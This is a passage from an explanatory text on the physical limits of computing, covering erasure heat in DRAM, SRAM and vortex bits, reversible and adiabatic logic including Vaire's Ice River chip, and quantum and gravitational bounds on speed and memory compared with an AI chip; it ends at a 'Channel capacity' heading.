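The adjusted piston described earlier was set for bits that are 0 nine times out of ten. When the bits were equally likely to be 0 or 1, it released 0.51 kT more heat per bit than a plain reset. This excess is called a mismatch cost, and it arises when a device tuned to one input distribution receives another.

Wolpert and colleagues give the general formula. Let q be the input distribution for which a device produces the least entropy and p the distribution it actually receives, and let q′ and p′ be what the operation turns them into. In units of k,

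entropy production for p = entropy production for q + D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)

where D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. A reset sends every input to 0, so its last term vanishes. For fair bits in the adjusted piston, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is 0.51, in agreement with the direct calculation.

Nearly every computer dissipates this extra energy, because its clock makes it repeat the same physical process each cycle while the probability distribution over its states changes. Wolpert and colleagues give the example of a simple machine that reads a string of a's and b's and checks that it never contains more than two b's in a row. At the start its state is certain. After one letter it has two possible states, and after two letters it has three. A process optimized for any one of these distributions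 is not optimal for the others.

Circuits also waste heat when they erase correlated bits separately. If two cells hold copies of the same random bit, erasing each one independently releases twice the minimum heat for the pair, even if each eraser releases only the minimum for a single bit. The wasted heat equals the mutual information between the cells, in bits, times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. Many bits in a processor are correlated in this way.

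A device designed to reset bits that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases extra heat when the actual bits don't fit that description. This extra heat is at most kT ln 2 per bit, which equals the Landauer bound for a random bit, so it cannot explain why a chip releases thousands of times more.

The minimum heat for a whole computation depends on where the accounting starts and stops. Wolpert and colleagues consider a circuit that runs repeatedly on fresh random inputs. Its entropy is the same at the start and end of each round, so the Landauer bound for the round is zero and all the heat is entropy production. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) counts heat from when the data are loaded until only the answer remains. The minimum is then kT ln 2 times the entropy of the inputs minus the entropy of the output. For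 fitting a straight line through the origin, almost all of this heat comes from discarding the data, mostly from the numbers' significant digits, which are much less predictable than their exponents. A million data points in FP16 hold at most 32 million bits, so this minimum is below 10⁻¹³ joules at 300 kelvin.

### The memory cells in computers

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bit line. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in DRAM cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) measured the heat of erasing such a cell. Their silicon capacitor was so small that adding a single electron took an energy of about a third of kT. A neighboring transistor detected each electron entering or leaving the capacitor, and they calculated the heat from these movements.

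They ran 2,000 erasure cycles at 300 kelvin, half starting from a 0 and half from a 1. In each cycle, they set the bit line midway between the voltages for 0 and 1, waited for the charge to settle, and slowly moved the line to the voltage for 1. The settling step released nearly all the heat, and the total did not depend on how fast the charge settled. The efficiency (the Landauer minimum divided by the actual heat) was below 1 at every error rate and fell as the erasure became more reliable.

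The reason is that the starting state is out of equilibrium. In a two-valley memory, each stored value rests at the bottom of its own valley. A DRAM capacitor has a single valley, whose position depends on the bit line's voltage. When the line moves to the midpoint voltage, a stored 0 and a stored 1 are both partway up the slope, and the charge flows irreversibly toward the bottom. Starting the line at the voltage that matches the stored value would avoid this drop, but erasure has to use the same procedure for both values.

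Moving the two voltages further apart reduces errors but makes the drop larger. Shimizu and colleagues' formulas give about 4.3 kT of heat in their main example, where roughly one erasure in 700 fails, and about 30 kT for one failure in 10¹⁵. As with the barrier, the energy grows logarithmically with the required reliability, but here that energy becomes heat.

NTT's *The Cost of Remembering* (2026) concludes that slowing a device down cannot reduce its energy use indefinitely. The bead experiments show that this holds for this kind of cell but not for memory in general. Shimizu and colleagues expect the constraint to apply widely in electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

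In *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, Chen and Limmer (2026) simulated DRAM and SRAM and searched for the best way to vary the control voltages. DRAM released the least heat when erasure was slow, but the heat leveled off at about CV²/4, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage difference between a stored 0 and 1. For their tiny capacitor, with V at six thermal voltages, that is 90 kT, or 130 times the Landauer bound. The NTT procedure should release half as much, CV²/8, because the voltage changes by only V/2 whichever value is stored.

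SRAM behaved differently. Its cell is a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input, and each holds the other's output steady. *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito, 2021) describes the stored values as non-equilibrium states that need a power supply to maintain them. Current constantly leaks through the cell and heats it. In Chen and Limmer's simulations, short erasures left errors and long ones accumulated leakage heat, so the best duration lay in between, around the point where the error rate stopped falling. At six thermal voltages, the least heat was about CV², or 360 kT. This optimum matters less in practice, because a powered SRAM cell leaks even when it is not being erased.

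The minimum energy needed to erase a bit in a single-electron device depends on more than temperature. *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (Dunlop et al., 2025) derives a tighter lower bound for a bit stored in a quantum dot, a speck of material that holds or lacks one extra electron. The voltage across the dot adds to the minimum, as does the blurring of the electron's energy when it can leave the dot quickly. This blurring becomes comparable to kT at 300 kelvin if the electron stays for only about 25 femtoseconds. Dunlop et al. find that these two contributions can greatly exceed the thermal one.

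### A superconducting vortex as a bit

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the bound with a superconducting vortex, a tiny whirl of current that carries magnetic field through a superconductor. Vortices stick at defects, so two defects a few nanometers apart make a two-valley memory. The group cooled a niobium film to 4.2 kelvin, pushed a single vortex back and forth with an alternating current, and tracked it with a magnetic sensor to within a fraction of a nanometer. They calculated the work from the force and the lag in the vortex's motion.

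The lowest work the group highlights for a strongly driven vortex is about four times kT ln 2 per full cycle. At 4.2 kelvin this is 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules, well below the Landauer bound at room temperature, but it excludes the energy for refrigeration. The experiment did not erase anything, because the steady alternating drive moved the vortex across and back from a known side. Erasure starts with the vortex on a random side and needs a crossing only half the time. The group therefore simulated a true erasure and found that it took about five times kT ln 2 at 150 kilohertz, averaged over 1,000 runs. For a practical device, they extrapolated to about ten times kT ln 2 at 250 megahertz.

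Under slow driving, the measured work fell below kT ln 2. This doesn't violate the bound, because a vortex that has time to hop between valleys on its own isn't storing a bit. The pair of valleys that gave the figure of four has the same weakness. Without any drive, the vortex hopped between them about 7,000 times a second, so it would lose its data in a fraction of a millisecond. Another pair would hold a bit for about 12 days, according to the simulations, but it had a higher barrier and took more work per cycle.

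## Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything would avoid the heat that erasure produces. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer considered this idea but dropped it because a machine that recorded every operation would quickly fill its memory. In 1973 Bennett showed how such a machine could clear its memory without erasing information. Engineers have since built circuits that recover part of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat.

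### Reversible gates

An operation is logically reversible if its output always determines its input. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, fails this test:

| a | b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three different inputs give 0. If a and b are independent fair bits, they have 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so replacing the inputs with the output discards 1.19 bits.

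The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves a and b alone and flips c if a and b are both 1:

| Input (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The Toffoli gate's eight possible inputs give eight different outputs, so the gate is reversible, and applying it twice restores the input. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b, and if it starts at 1, it ends as a NAND b. Any logic function can be built from NAND, so Toffoli gates can carry out any computation, given enough cells that start in a known state. But each AND keeps its inputs and uses up a blank cell, so a long program produces a lot of leftover data.

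### Bennett's constructions

Bennett's 1973 method clears the leftovers in three stages:

1. The machine runs the program forwards with reversible gates and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate cell to blank and leaves the copy of the answer untouched.

Computing a AND b AND c is a small example of this. The machine needs a scratch cell and an answer cell, both starting at 0. One Toffoli gate puts a AND b in the scratch cell. Another flips the answer cell if the scratch cell and c are both 1. Repeating the first gate then returns the scratch cell to 0. This last step raises the gate count from two to three, but leaves only the inputs and the answer.

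Running backwards, or uncomputing, roughly doubles the running time. The larger problem is memory, because by the end of the forward run the machine holds a record of every step. In 1989 Bennett found a way to trade extra time for less memory. The machine computes its state at the midpoint of the program and saves it, then continues to the end and saves that state too. It then runs the first half in reverse to clear the midpoint state. It applies the same procedure within each half, down to short segments. Doubling the length of the program then triples the running time but adds only one saved state.

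The machine can also divide the program into more than two parts at each level. For a program of 1,024 segments, the options compare as follows:

| Method | States saved at once | Segments run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, overwriting as it goes | 1 | 1,024 |
| Reversible, saving every state | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Reversible, 32 parts at each level | 63 | 3,969 |
| Reversible, 2 parts at each level | 11 | 59,049 |

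Bennett proved that a program of T steps can run reversibly in time proportional to T¹⁺ᵋ, for any ε above zero, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of T. The constant factors grow as ε shrinks.

### What still needs erasing

A machine that computes without erasing does not have to accumulate intermediate results. The input determines them, so the machine can use the input to return their cells to blank, just as it can use a copy of a bit to clear the original.

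The machine usually has to keep the input, because several inputs may lead to the same answer. But if a function gives every input a different answer, as encryption with a known key does, and the machine can also calculate the function's inverse, it can uncompute the input from the answer.

Once nobody needs the input or the answer, the machine can uncompute the answer and erase the input, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of the input's entropy. If a program takes 1,000 random bits and runs for a million steps, each overwriting a 64-bit number, an ordinary computer resets 64 million bits, while a reversible one needs to erase only the 1,000 input bits at the end.

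Noise adds to this total because correcting the bits it flips also requires erasure. A reversible computer that runs indefinitely must therefore still erase some information.

### Recovering the charge

Logical reversibility saves little energy if the circuit throws away its electric charge at every step, as ordinary CMOS does. To write a 1, CMOS connects a wire and the transistors attached to it, with total capacitance C, to a supply at voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at that voltage, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat, whatever the resistance of the path. Writing a 0 then drains the wire to ground, which turns the stored ½CV² into heat too.

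In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t. The wire's voltage follows closely behind, so the current is nearly constant at CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, which over the whole ramp gives

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. It has the same form as the formula for the work needed to drag a bead through water, with charge in place of distance and resistance in place of friction.

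A voltage ramp lasting 100 RC releases 0.01 CV² of heat, one-fiftieth as much as abrupt charging. Lowering the voltage at the same rate returns the charge to the supply and releases another 0.01 CV². If R is 5,000 ohms and C is a femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), RC is 5 trillionths of a second and each ramp takes half a nanosecond.

The circuit can recover the charge only if it has other data that determine whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, because the supply has to start at the wire's voltage. Without those data, it connects the wire to the wrong voltage and charge flows abruptly, much as in the DRAM cell that Shimizu and colleagues measured. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit therefore loses a full CV². He puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the Landauer bound, so logical reversibility starts to save energy far above that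 bound.

### Twice as many chips at half the speed

When an adiabatic chip runs at half speed, each ramp takes twice as long, so each operation releases half the heat. The chip also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips do the work of the original at half its power. In an interview for *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London startup Vaire Computing, says that slowing the clock by a factor of two cuts energy by a factor of four. The factor of four is the reduction in one chip's power, while the energy per operation halves.

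Slowing an ordinary chip at a fixed voltage doesn't reduce the energy it uses per switch, because that energy, ½CV², doesn't depend on speed. The chip can save some energy by lowering its voltage as it slows. Trading speed for energy also requires work that can be split across many processors. Much of AI's work can be, which is why Quanta Magazine calls AI the most promising application of reversible computing.

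Several costs reduce the saving. The energy of a real adiabatic circuit per cycle, as Thornton gives it, is roughly

E(t) ≈ (RC/t) CV² + E(residue) + P(leak) × t

The residue comes from imperfections such as the minimum voltage at which a transistor turns on, and slowing the circuit doesn't reduce it. Leakage is current that seeps through transistors even when they are off, so a slower cycle loses more energy to it. Suppose leakage loses 0.0001 CV² when the ramp lasts 100 RC. Running ten times slower cuts the ramp heat from 0.01 to 0.001 CV² but raises the leakage loss to 0.001 CV². Their sum, 0.002 CV², is the minimum at any speed. Thornton warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit is not meaningful without the speed at which it was obtained.

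Adiabatic circuits also move more charge. Most designs represent each bit with a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and they charge one wire of the pair on every cycle whether or not the bit changes. An ordinary wire uses energy only when its value changes, so one that charges and drains once in ten cycles averages 0.1 CV² per cycle, compared with 0.02 CV² for adiabatic ramps of 100 RC. The fiftyfold advantage shrinks to fivefold, or to 2.5-fold if uncomputing doubles the number of operations.

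The power supply has to produce the ramps and take the charge back, usually by letting energy oscillate between the circuit and an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field. About as much energy flows in and out of the logic each cycle as in an ordinary chip, so even a small fractional loss matters. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programs have built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a commercial product, which the paper attributes mainly to losses in the inductors. It proposes superconducting inductors instead, and estimates that one layer of them could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin, but that an AI processor like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

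The extra chips cost money as well. If a $30,000 AI chip draws a kilowatt for five years, its electricity costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying a second chip and running both at half speed would save $1,750 of electricity but add $30,000 of hardware. At that electricity price, buying extra chips to save energy makes sense only if adiabatic chips become much cheaper or the site can't get more power.

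### Ice River

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the most prominent attempt so far to combine reversible logic with a resonator, the oscillating circuit that supplies and recovers the charge. It has both on one piece of silicon, made with a 22-nanometer CMOS process. In the Science News article *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, says that no earlier physical chip had both.

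Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the company's measure of success, the recovery factor, as the energy used in the logic divided by the energy dissipated per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. A factor of 2 means the chip recovers half the energy, and in general the share recovered is 1 − 1/factor.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives energy recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. The capacitors therefore recovered 44% of their energy and the adder 29%. Both fell short of the factor of 2 that simulations had predicted. Kahn's *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (2025) reported that Vaire was already citing a 50% saving in May 2025, before the August test.

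Science News reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. This matches the adder's recovery factor, and Quantum Zeitgeist says the comparison was between the resonator and a standard square-wave driver. If the 30% comes from that comparison, it measures what Vaire gained by recycling charge in its own circuit, and the saving over a well-optimized ordinary adder could be smaller or even zero. Earley said that Vaire had deliberately kept the chip's logic simple and unoptimized, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area (Clarke, *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*).

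That second chip has not appeared publicly. In late November 2026, Vaire's website had no announcement of a successor to Ice River. Von Hippel had reported that the company planned a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

A later chip from the University of Edinburgh saved more energy, but at a much lower speed. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a network of 16 artificial neurons whose weights are fixed by the sizes of capacitors. It sorts 8-by-8-pixel images of arrows into four directions with over 95% accuracy. At 1 megahertz, it used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than a simulated equivalent without charge recovery. The energy measurement focused on the supply that drives the weights, while each neuron's output stage runs on an ordinary supply. The chip recovers charge but isn't logically reversible,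 because each neuron reduces its inputs to a single bit.

### The 4,000-fold claim

Earley has said the technology could in principle improve performance 4,000-fold over 10 to 15 years (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). Von Hippel gives the same number as a theoretical estimate of the efficiency gain.

Some simulations do reach this range. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from the US national laboratory Sandia, reports a simulated circuit in an old 350-nanometer process that used as little as 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per device per cycle, compared with more than 10⁻¹⁴ for ordinary CMOS. That reduces energy use by a factor of up to about 5,000. After allowing for the extra circuitry, Sandia claims only that the saving exceeds 99%, or a factor of 100.

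A 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency requires losing no more than 0.025% of the logic energy per cycle. Ice River's adder lost 71%. Vaire has planned a better resonator, based on a tiny mechanical oscillator, that it expects to recover 99.97% of the energy. Even if the logic lost nothing, this resonator would limit the gain to about 3,300-fold.

Speed is an even bigger obstacle. By the ramp formula, a 4,000-fold reduction needs ramps of 8,000 RC, 80 times slower than the ramps that give a fiftyfold reduction. A machine would need 80 times as many circuits to make up for the lost speed, and leakage would have to be low enough that such a slow clock still saved energy. Lower resistance would ease the problem, but no chip has yet shown anything close to the required combination. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. That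 may well be true, but Vaire's recovery factor of 1.41 is weak evidence that a factor of 4,000 is achievable.

### What a neural network discards

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying weights by activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) and adding up the products. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, each output is a sum of 10,000 products, so the layer performs 100 million multiplications.

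Rounding discards information throughout this computation. An FP16 number has 11 significant binary digits, so the product of two has up to 22, and rounding drops about half of them. Keeping the dropped digits for one pass through the layer would take about 140 megabytes, compared with 20 kilobytes for the outputs.

Exact arithmetic avoids most of this. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers, a 32-bit running total can hold the exact sum of more than 100,000 products. Adding a product to the total is logically reversible because the weight and the activation are still in memory, so the machine can recompute their product and subtract it.

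The remaining losses come at the end of each sum. The chip rounds the total to 8 bits and usually applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and so discards its size. It then clears the total for the next sum. Later it overwrites the activations of earlier layers to save memory.

Making all of this reversible would require much more computation. To clear a total without erasing it, the chip would have to subtract all 10,000 products again, which doubles the arithmetic. Clearing the activations with Bennett's method would add further computation. For a network of 64 layers, the chip could save every layer's output and perform 127 layer computations, or save only 7 outputs and perform 729.

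Simply erasing these values would take much less energy. For each output, the chip must erase a 32-bit total and, eventually, an 8-bit activation, which takes 40 CV² at CV² per bit. If each multiplication charges and drains 200 wires, ordinary circuits would use 2 million CV² on the 10,000 multiplications needed for that output. Even if adiabatic circuits cut this 4,000-fold to 500 CV², ordinary erasure would add only 8%.

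A sensible reversible AI chip would therefore do the multiplications reversibly and erase the results in the ordinary way. Thornton likewise expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive arithmetic in accelerators, with conventional circuits handling control, and thinks it is unlikely to be used in general-purpose processors. The chip would still have to fetch its weights from memory, and reversible arithmetic doesn't reduce the energy lost in conventional DRAM.

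## Quantum and gravitational limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics and gravity would still limit the speed and memory of a computer that released no heat. These limits depend on the computer's energy and size.

### Energy and the time to change state

A computer carries out an operation by moving from one physical state to another. The states that represent 0 and 1 must be orthogonal, which means that a measurement can always tell them apart.

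A quantum state is generally a superposition, or combination, of several energy levels. Each component has a phase, and the phase of a component with energy Eₙ completes Eₙ/h cycles per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Components with different energies therefore shift in phase relative to one another, which turns one state into another. A state with a single energy has no such relative shift, so it never changes observably.

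The simplest case combines equal parts of energy 0 and energy 2E, so the average energy is E. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting state when the second hand has made half a turn, which takes a time h/4E. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that no state with the same average energy can do this sooner:

τ ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

Here ħ is h/2π and E is the average energy above the ground state, the lowest-energy state the system has. The proof takes a few lines. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is S = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), where pₙ is the probability of finding energy Eₙ. Orthogonal states have zero overlap. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), and applying this to every term gives

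Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had found an older bound in 1945:

τ ≥ πħ/2ΔE

ΔE is the standard deviation of the energy, which measures its spread instead of its average. This bound alone doesn't stop a system with little energy from changing very fast. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of having a million units of energy and otherwise has none. Its average energy is 1 unit but its spread is 1,000, so the Mandelstam–Tamm bound allows a change 1,000 times faster than the Margolus–Levitin bound does. (This particular state never becomes orthogonal to its starting state, because nearly all of it stays still.)

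Both bounds hold, so the longer time applies. Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026) explain in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* that this combined bound is tight for a system in a definite quantum state under constant forces. When the forces vary, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound still holds for the time-averaged spread. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) uses this to infer the minimum energy spread that a quantum computer's gates require from their speed. Thermal noise makes the Margolus–Levitin bound harder to reach. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system with some probability of being in every possible state can never reach it exactly.

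A computation usually needs a long sequence of different states. Margolus and Levitin showed that each step in such a sequence takes at least h/2E on average, twice the minimum for an oscillation between two states. One joule therefore allows about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. A bit with an energy of only kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin needs at least 58 femtoseconds to flip.

### Energy held and energy released

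The E in these bounds is the energy in the system, whereas the Landauer bound concerns energy that leaves as heat. Lloyd describes a logic gate as taking energy from a store such as a battery and returning it after the operation. A joule that stays in the machine can support 3 × 10³³ steps in every second it runs. A joule used to erase random bits at 300 kelvin can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ of them and is then lost as heat. Cooling the machine lowers the Landauer bound but doesn't change the quantum speed limits.

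Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more gates doesn't raise a machine's maximum total speed. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each can run only a thousandth as fast as a single gate using all of it.

### Bremermann's limit

In 1962, the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a maximum computing speed for any piece of matter. He took the energy–time uncertainty principle to mean that processing one bit in a time t requires an energy of at least h/t. A mass m has a total energy of mc², so it could process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram,

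c²/h = (8.99 × 10¹⁶)/(6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second

A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this rate and testing one key per operation, could try every 256-bit encryption key in about two and a half minutes. Trying every 512-bit key would take it about 5 × 10⁷¹ years.

Bremermann's argument is not rigorous. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. The principle limits how fast a state can change, not how quickly someone can measure its energy. Bremermann also did not account for different states having the same energy, so counting energy levels can miss states that could hold information.

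Bremermann's figure is a good estimate but not a strict maximum. Margolus and Levitin's result for long sequences gives exactly that figure, c²/h per kilogram, if mc² is the highest energy in the superposition. If mc² is the average energy, the result is twice as large for long sequences and four times as large for a flip between two states.

### How much information fits in a region

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory by thinking about black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. If someone dropped a small object with enough entropy into a black hole, the hole's area might grow too little to make up for the entropy that disappeared, and total entropy would fall. To prevent this, the object's entropy must satisfy a limit that *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives as

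S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, and E is the object's total energy, including its mass energy. Dividing the limit by k ln 2 converts it to bits. One kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere (radius 6.2 centimeters) can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Bekenstein's argument relies on a black hole, but the gravitational constant cancels out of his formula. The constant does appear in the limit on how much information a region can hold when its mass can vary. This limit is proportional to the region's surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square meter. A one-liter sphere could therefore hold about 5 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but only if it were a black hole with seven times the mass of the Earth.

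The original bound limits the entropy of a finite region, which is not well defined in quantum field theory because even empty space has entropy. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) describes how to solve this by comparing the region with the same region when empty. The bound then follows because relative entropy, the quantum version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) calls this version, due to Horacio Casini, widely accepted and proven, but adds that it doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy. This hardly matters for hardware, because ordinary matter falls far short of the bound.

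### The ultimate laptop

In 2000, Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. At a rate of 4E/h simple operations per second, where E is the energy and h is Planck's constant, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Its memory depends on how many different states that energy allows in a liter. The entropy at thermal equilibrium is the logarithm of this number, and Lloyd calculated it by treating the contents as a gas of photons, for which S = 4E/3T. This gives a temperature of 590 million kelvin and an entropy of 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, or 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle would change the capacity only slightly. It is 11 orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume.

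Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. It would flip billions of times while light crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently.

No known technology could build this machine. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and it would hold as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. The radiation would press on the walls at about 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure. To compute, the machine would also have to control every particle exactly, even though the contents would look like random heat.

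Error correction makes the problem worse, because the laptop has to get rid of the information about which bits were wrong and can do so only by radiating it from its surface. At 590 million kelvin, the surface can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. Since the laptop performs over 10⁵⁰ operations per second, it can correct all its errors only if no more than about one operation in 10¹⁰ goes wrong. Even at that error rate, it would take in and radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would replace all its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

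He also estimates what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do without being turned into radiation. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimental quantum computers already store bits on single nuclei. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per second on each bit. With one bit per nucleus, the total is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is a more useful target but still a remote one.

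Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would leave the speed limit at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second but cut the memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 5 petabytes. The hole would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could read the answer from the hole's radiation.

Gravity may also lower the maximum speed of computation. Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that gravity restricts how accurately any clock can keep time. Their speed limits for the ultimate laptop are stricter than Lloyd's by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. These limits rely on untested ideas about quantum gravity.

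### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that each logical operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that a quantum computer does not have to do so.

Jordan's machine has one set of quantum bits (qubits) that holds the data and another that acts as a step counter. The counter starts in a superposition over many steps, forming a broad wave that moves along the counter as the program runs. He adds a long run of "do nothing" steps before and after the program's G operations, so the wave starts where no operation has happened yet and finishes mostly where all of them have. In his worked example, the final measurement yields a finished computation at least 88% of the time.

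A broad wave overlaps heavily with itself after moving one step, so consecutive states are far from orthogonal. The whole program passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. Broad waves can also have very low energy. The number of operations per second per joule above the ground state grows in proportion to G, so it has no upper limit as programs get longer. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the operations still happen in the right order because their timings are correlated.

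Sinitsyn (2017) gives a smaller example in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. A single qubit can do this by rotating 1/n of a half-turn for each 1. The remainders 0 and n leave it pointing in opposite directions, so one measurement at the end rules out one of them. Each rotation needs 1/n of the energy of a full half-turn made in the same time. But small errors in the rotations add up. With the accuracy of calcium-ion qubits at the time, Sinitsyn estimated a 10% chance of error after 10,000 characters.

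Sinitsyn nevertheless doubts the comparison in Jordan's paper. He considers Jordan's machine a simulator of a quantum circuit rather than a complete algorithm, and thinks it may be impossible to correct its errors without losing the energy advantage. Jordan also lists fault tolerance as an open question, and doesn't conclude that computing speed is unlimited. He suggests that a limit could still come from other physical facts, such as a maximum strength for the forces between qubits, or a maximum density of qubits combined with the finite speed of signals.

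The usual limit still holds for computers that pass through orthogonal states. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) analyzes such computers over a fixed running time and defines power as the starting energy divided by that time. The rate of operations can grow at most in proportion to power, or at most as the square root of power if the system that times the operations behaves classically. In the classical case, a hundred times the power allows at most ten times the speed. Woods also shows that quantum control could in theory get very close to the proportional limit.

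Jordan's objection therefore shows that energy alone doesn't limit the speed of every useful computation, and 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second isn't a proven upper limit for a kilogram of matter. The objection doesn't help present AI chips get around this limit, because their circuits hold distinguishable 0s and 1s at every step.

### The distance to an AI chip

Nvidia's Rubin, a current AI chip, performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FP4 operations per second. The comparison below assumes that the chip and its packaging have a mass of about a kilogram and that its memory holds 300 gigabytes (2.4 × 10¹² bits).

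Most of a chip's energy is in its mass, so a fairer speed comparison counts only the energy its circuits switch. A chip that draws 2,000 watts with a 2-gigahertz clock uses a millionth of a joule per cycle. The maximum speed is 4E/h operations per second, where E is the energy counted and h is Planck's constant, which gives this chip a limit of 6 × 10²⁷ operations per second.

| Limit | Value | Orders of magnitude above the chip |
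|---|---|---|
| Speed, all mass available as energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations/s | 34 |
| Speed, ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations/s | 23 |
| Speed, switching energy only | 6 × 10²⁷ operations/s | 11 |
| Memory, ultimate laptop | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 19 |
| Memory, one bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ bits | 13 |

The speed limits are measured in elementary logic operations, and one FP4 operation takes many of these. If it takes 100, every speed gap shrinks by a factor of 100, but the chip is still a factor of about a billion below the tightest limit in the table.

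## How much a noisy channel can carry

The chips in a computer have to exchange data, and noise corrupts some of it on the way. In 1948 Shannon proved that a noisy connection has a definite capacity, measured as a data rate. The sender and receiver can make errors as rare as they like at any rate below the capacity, but not above it.

### Channel capacity

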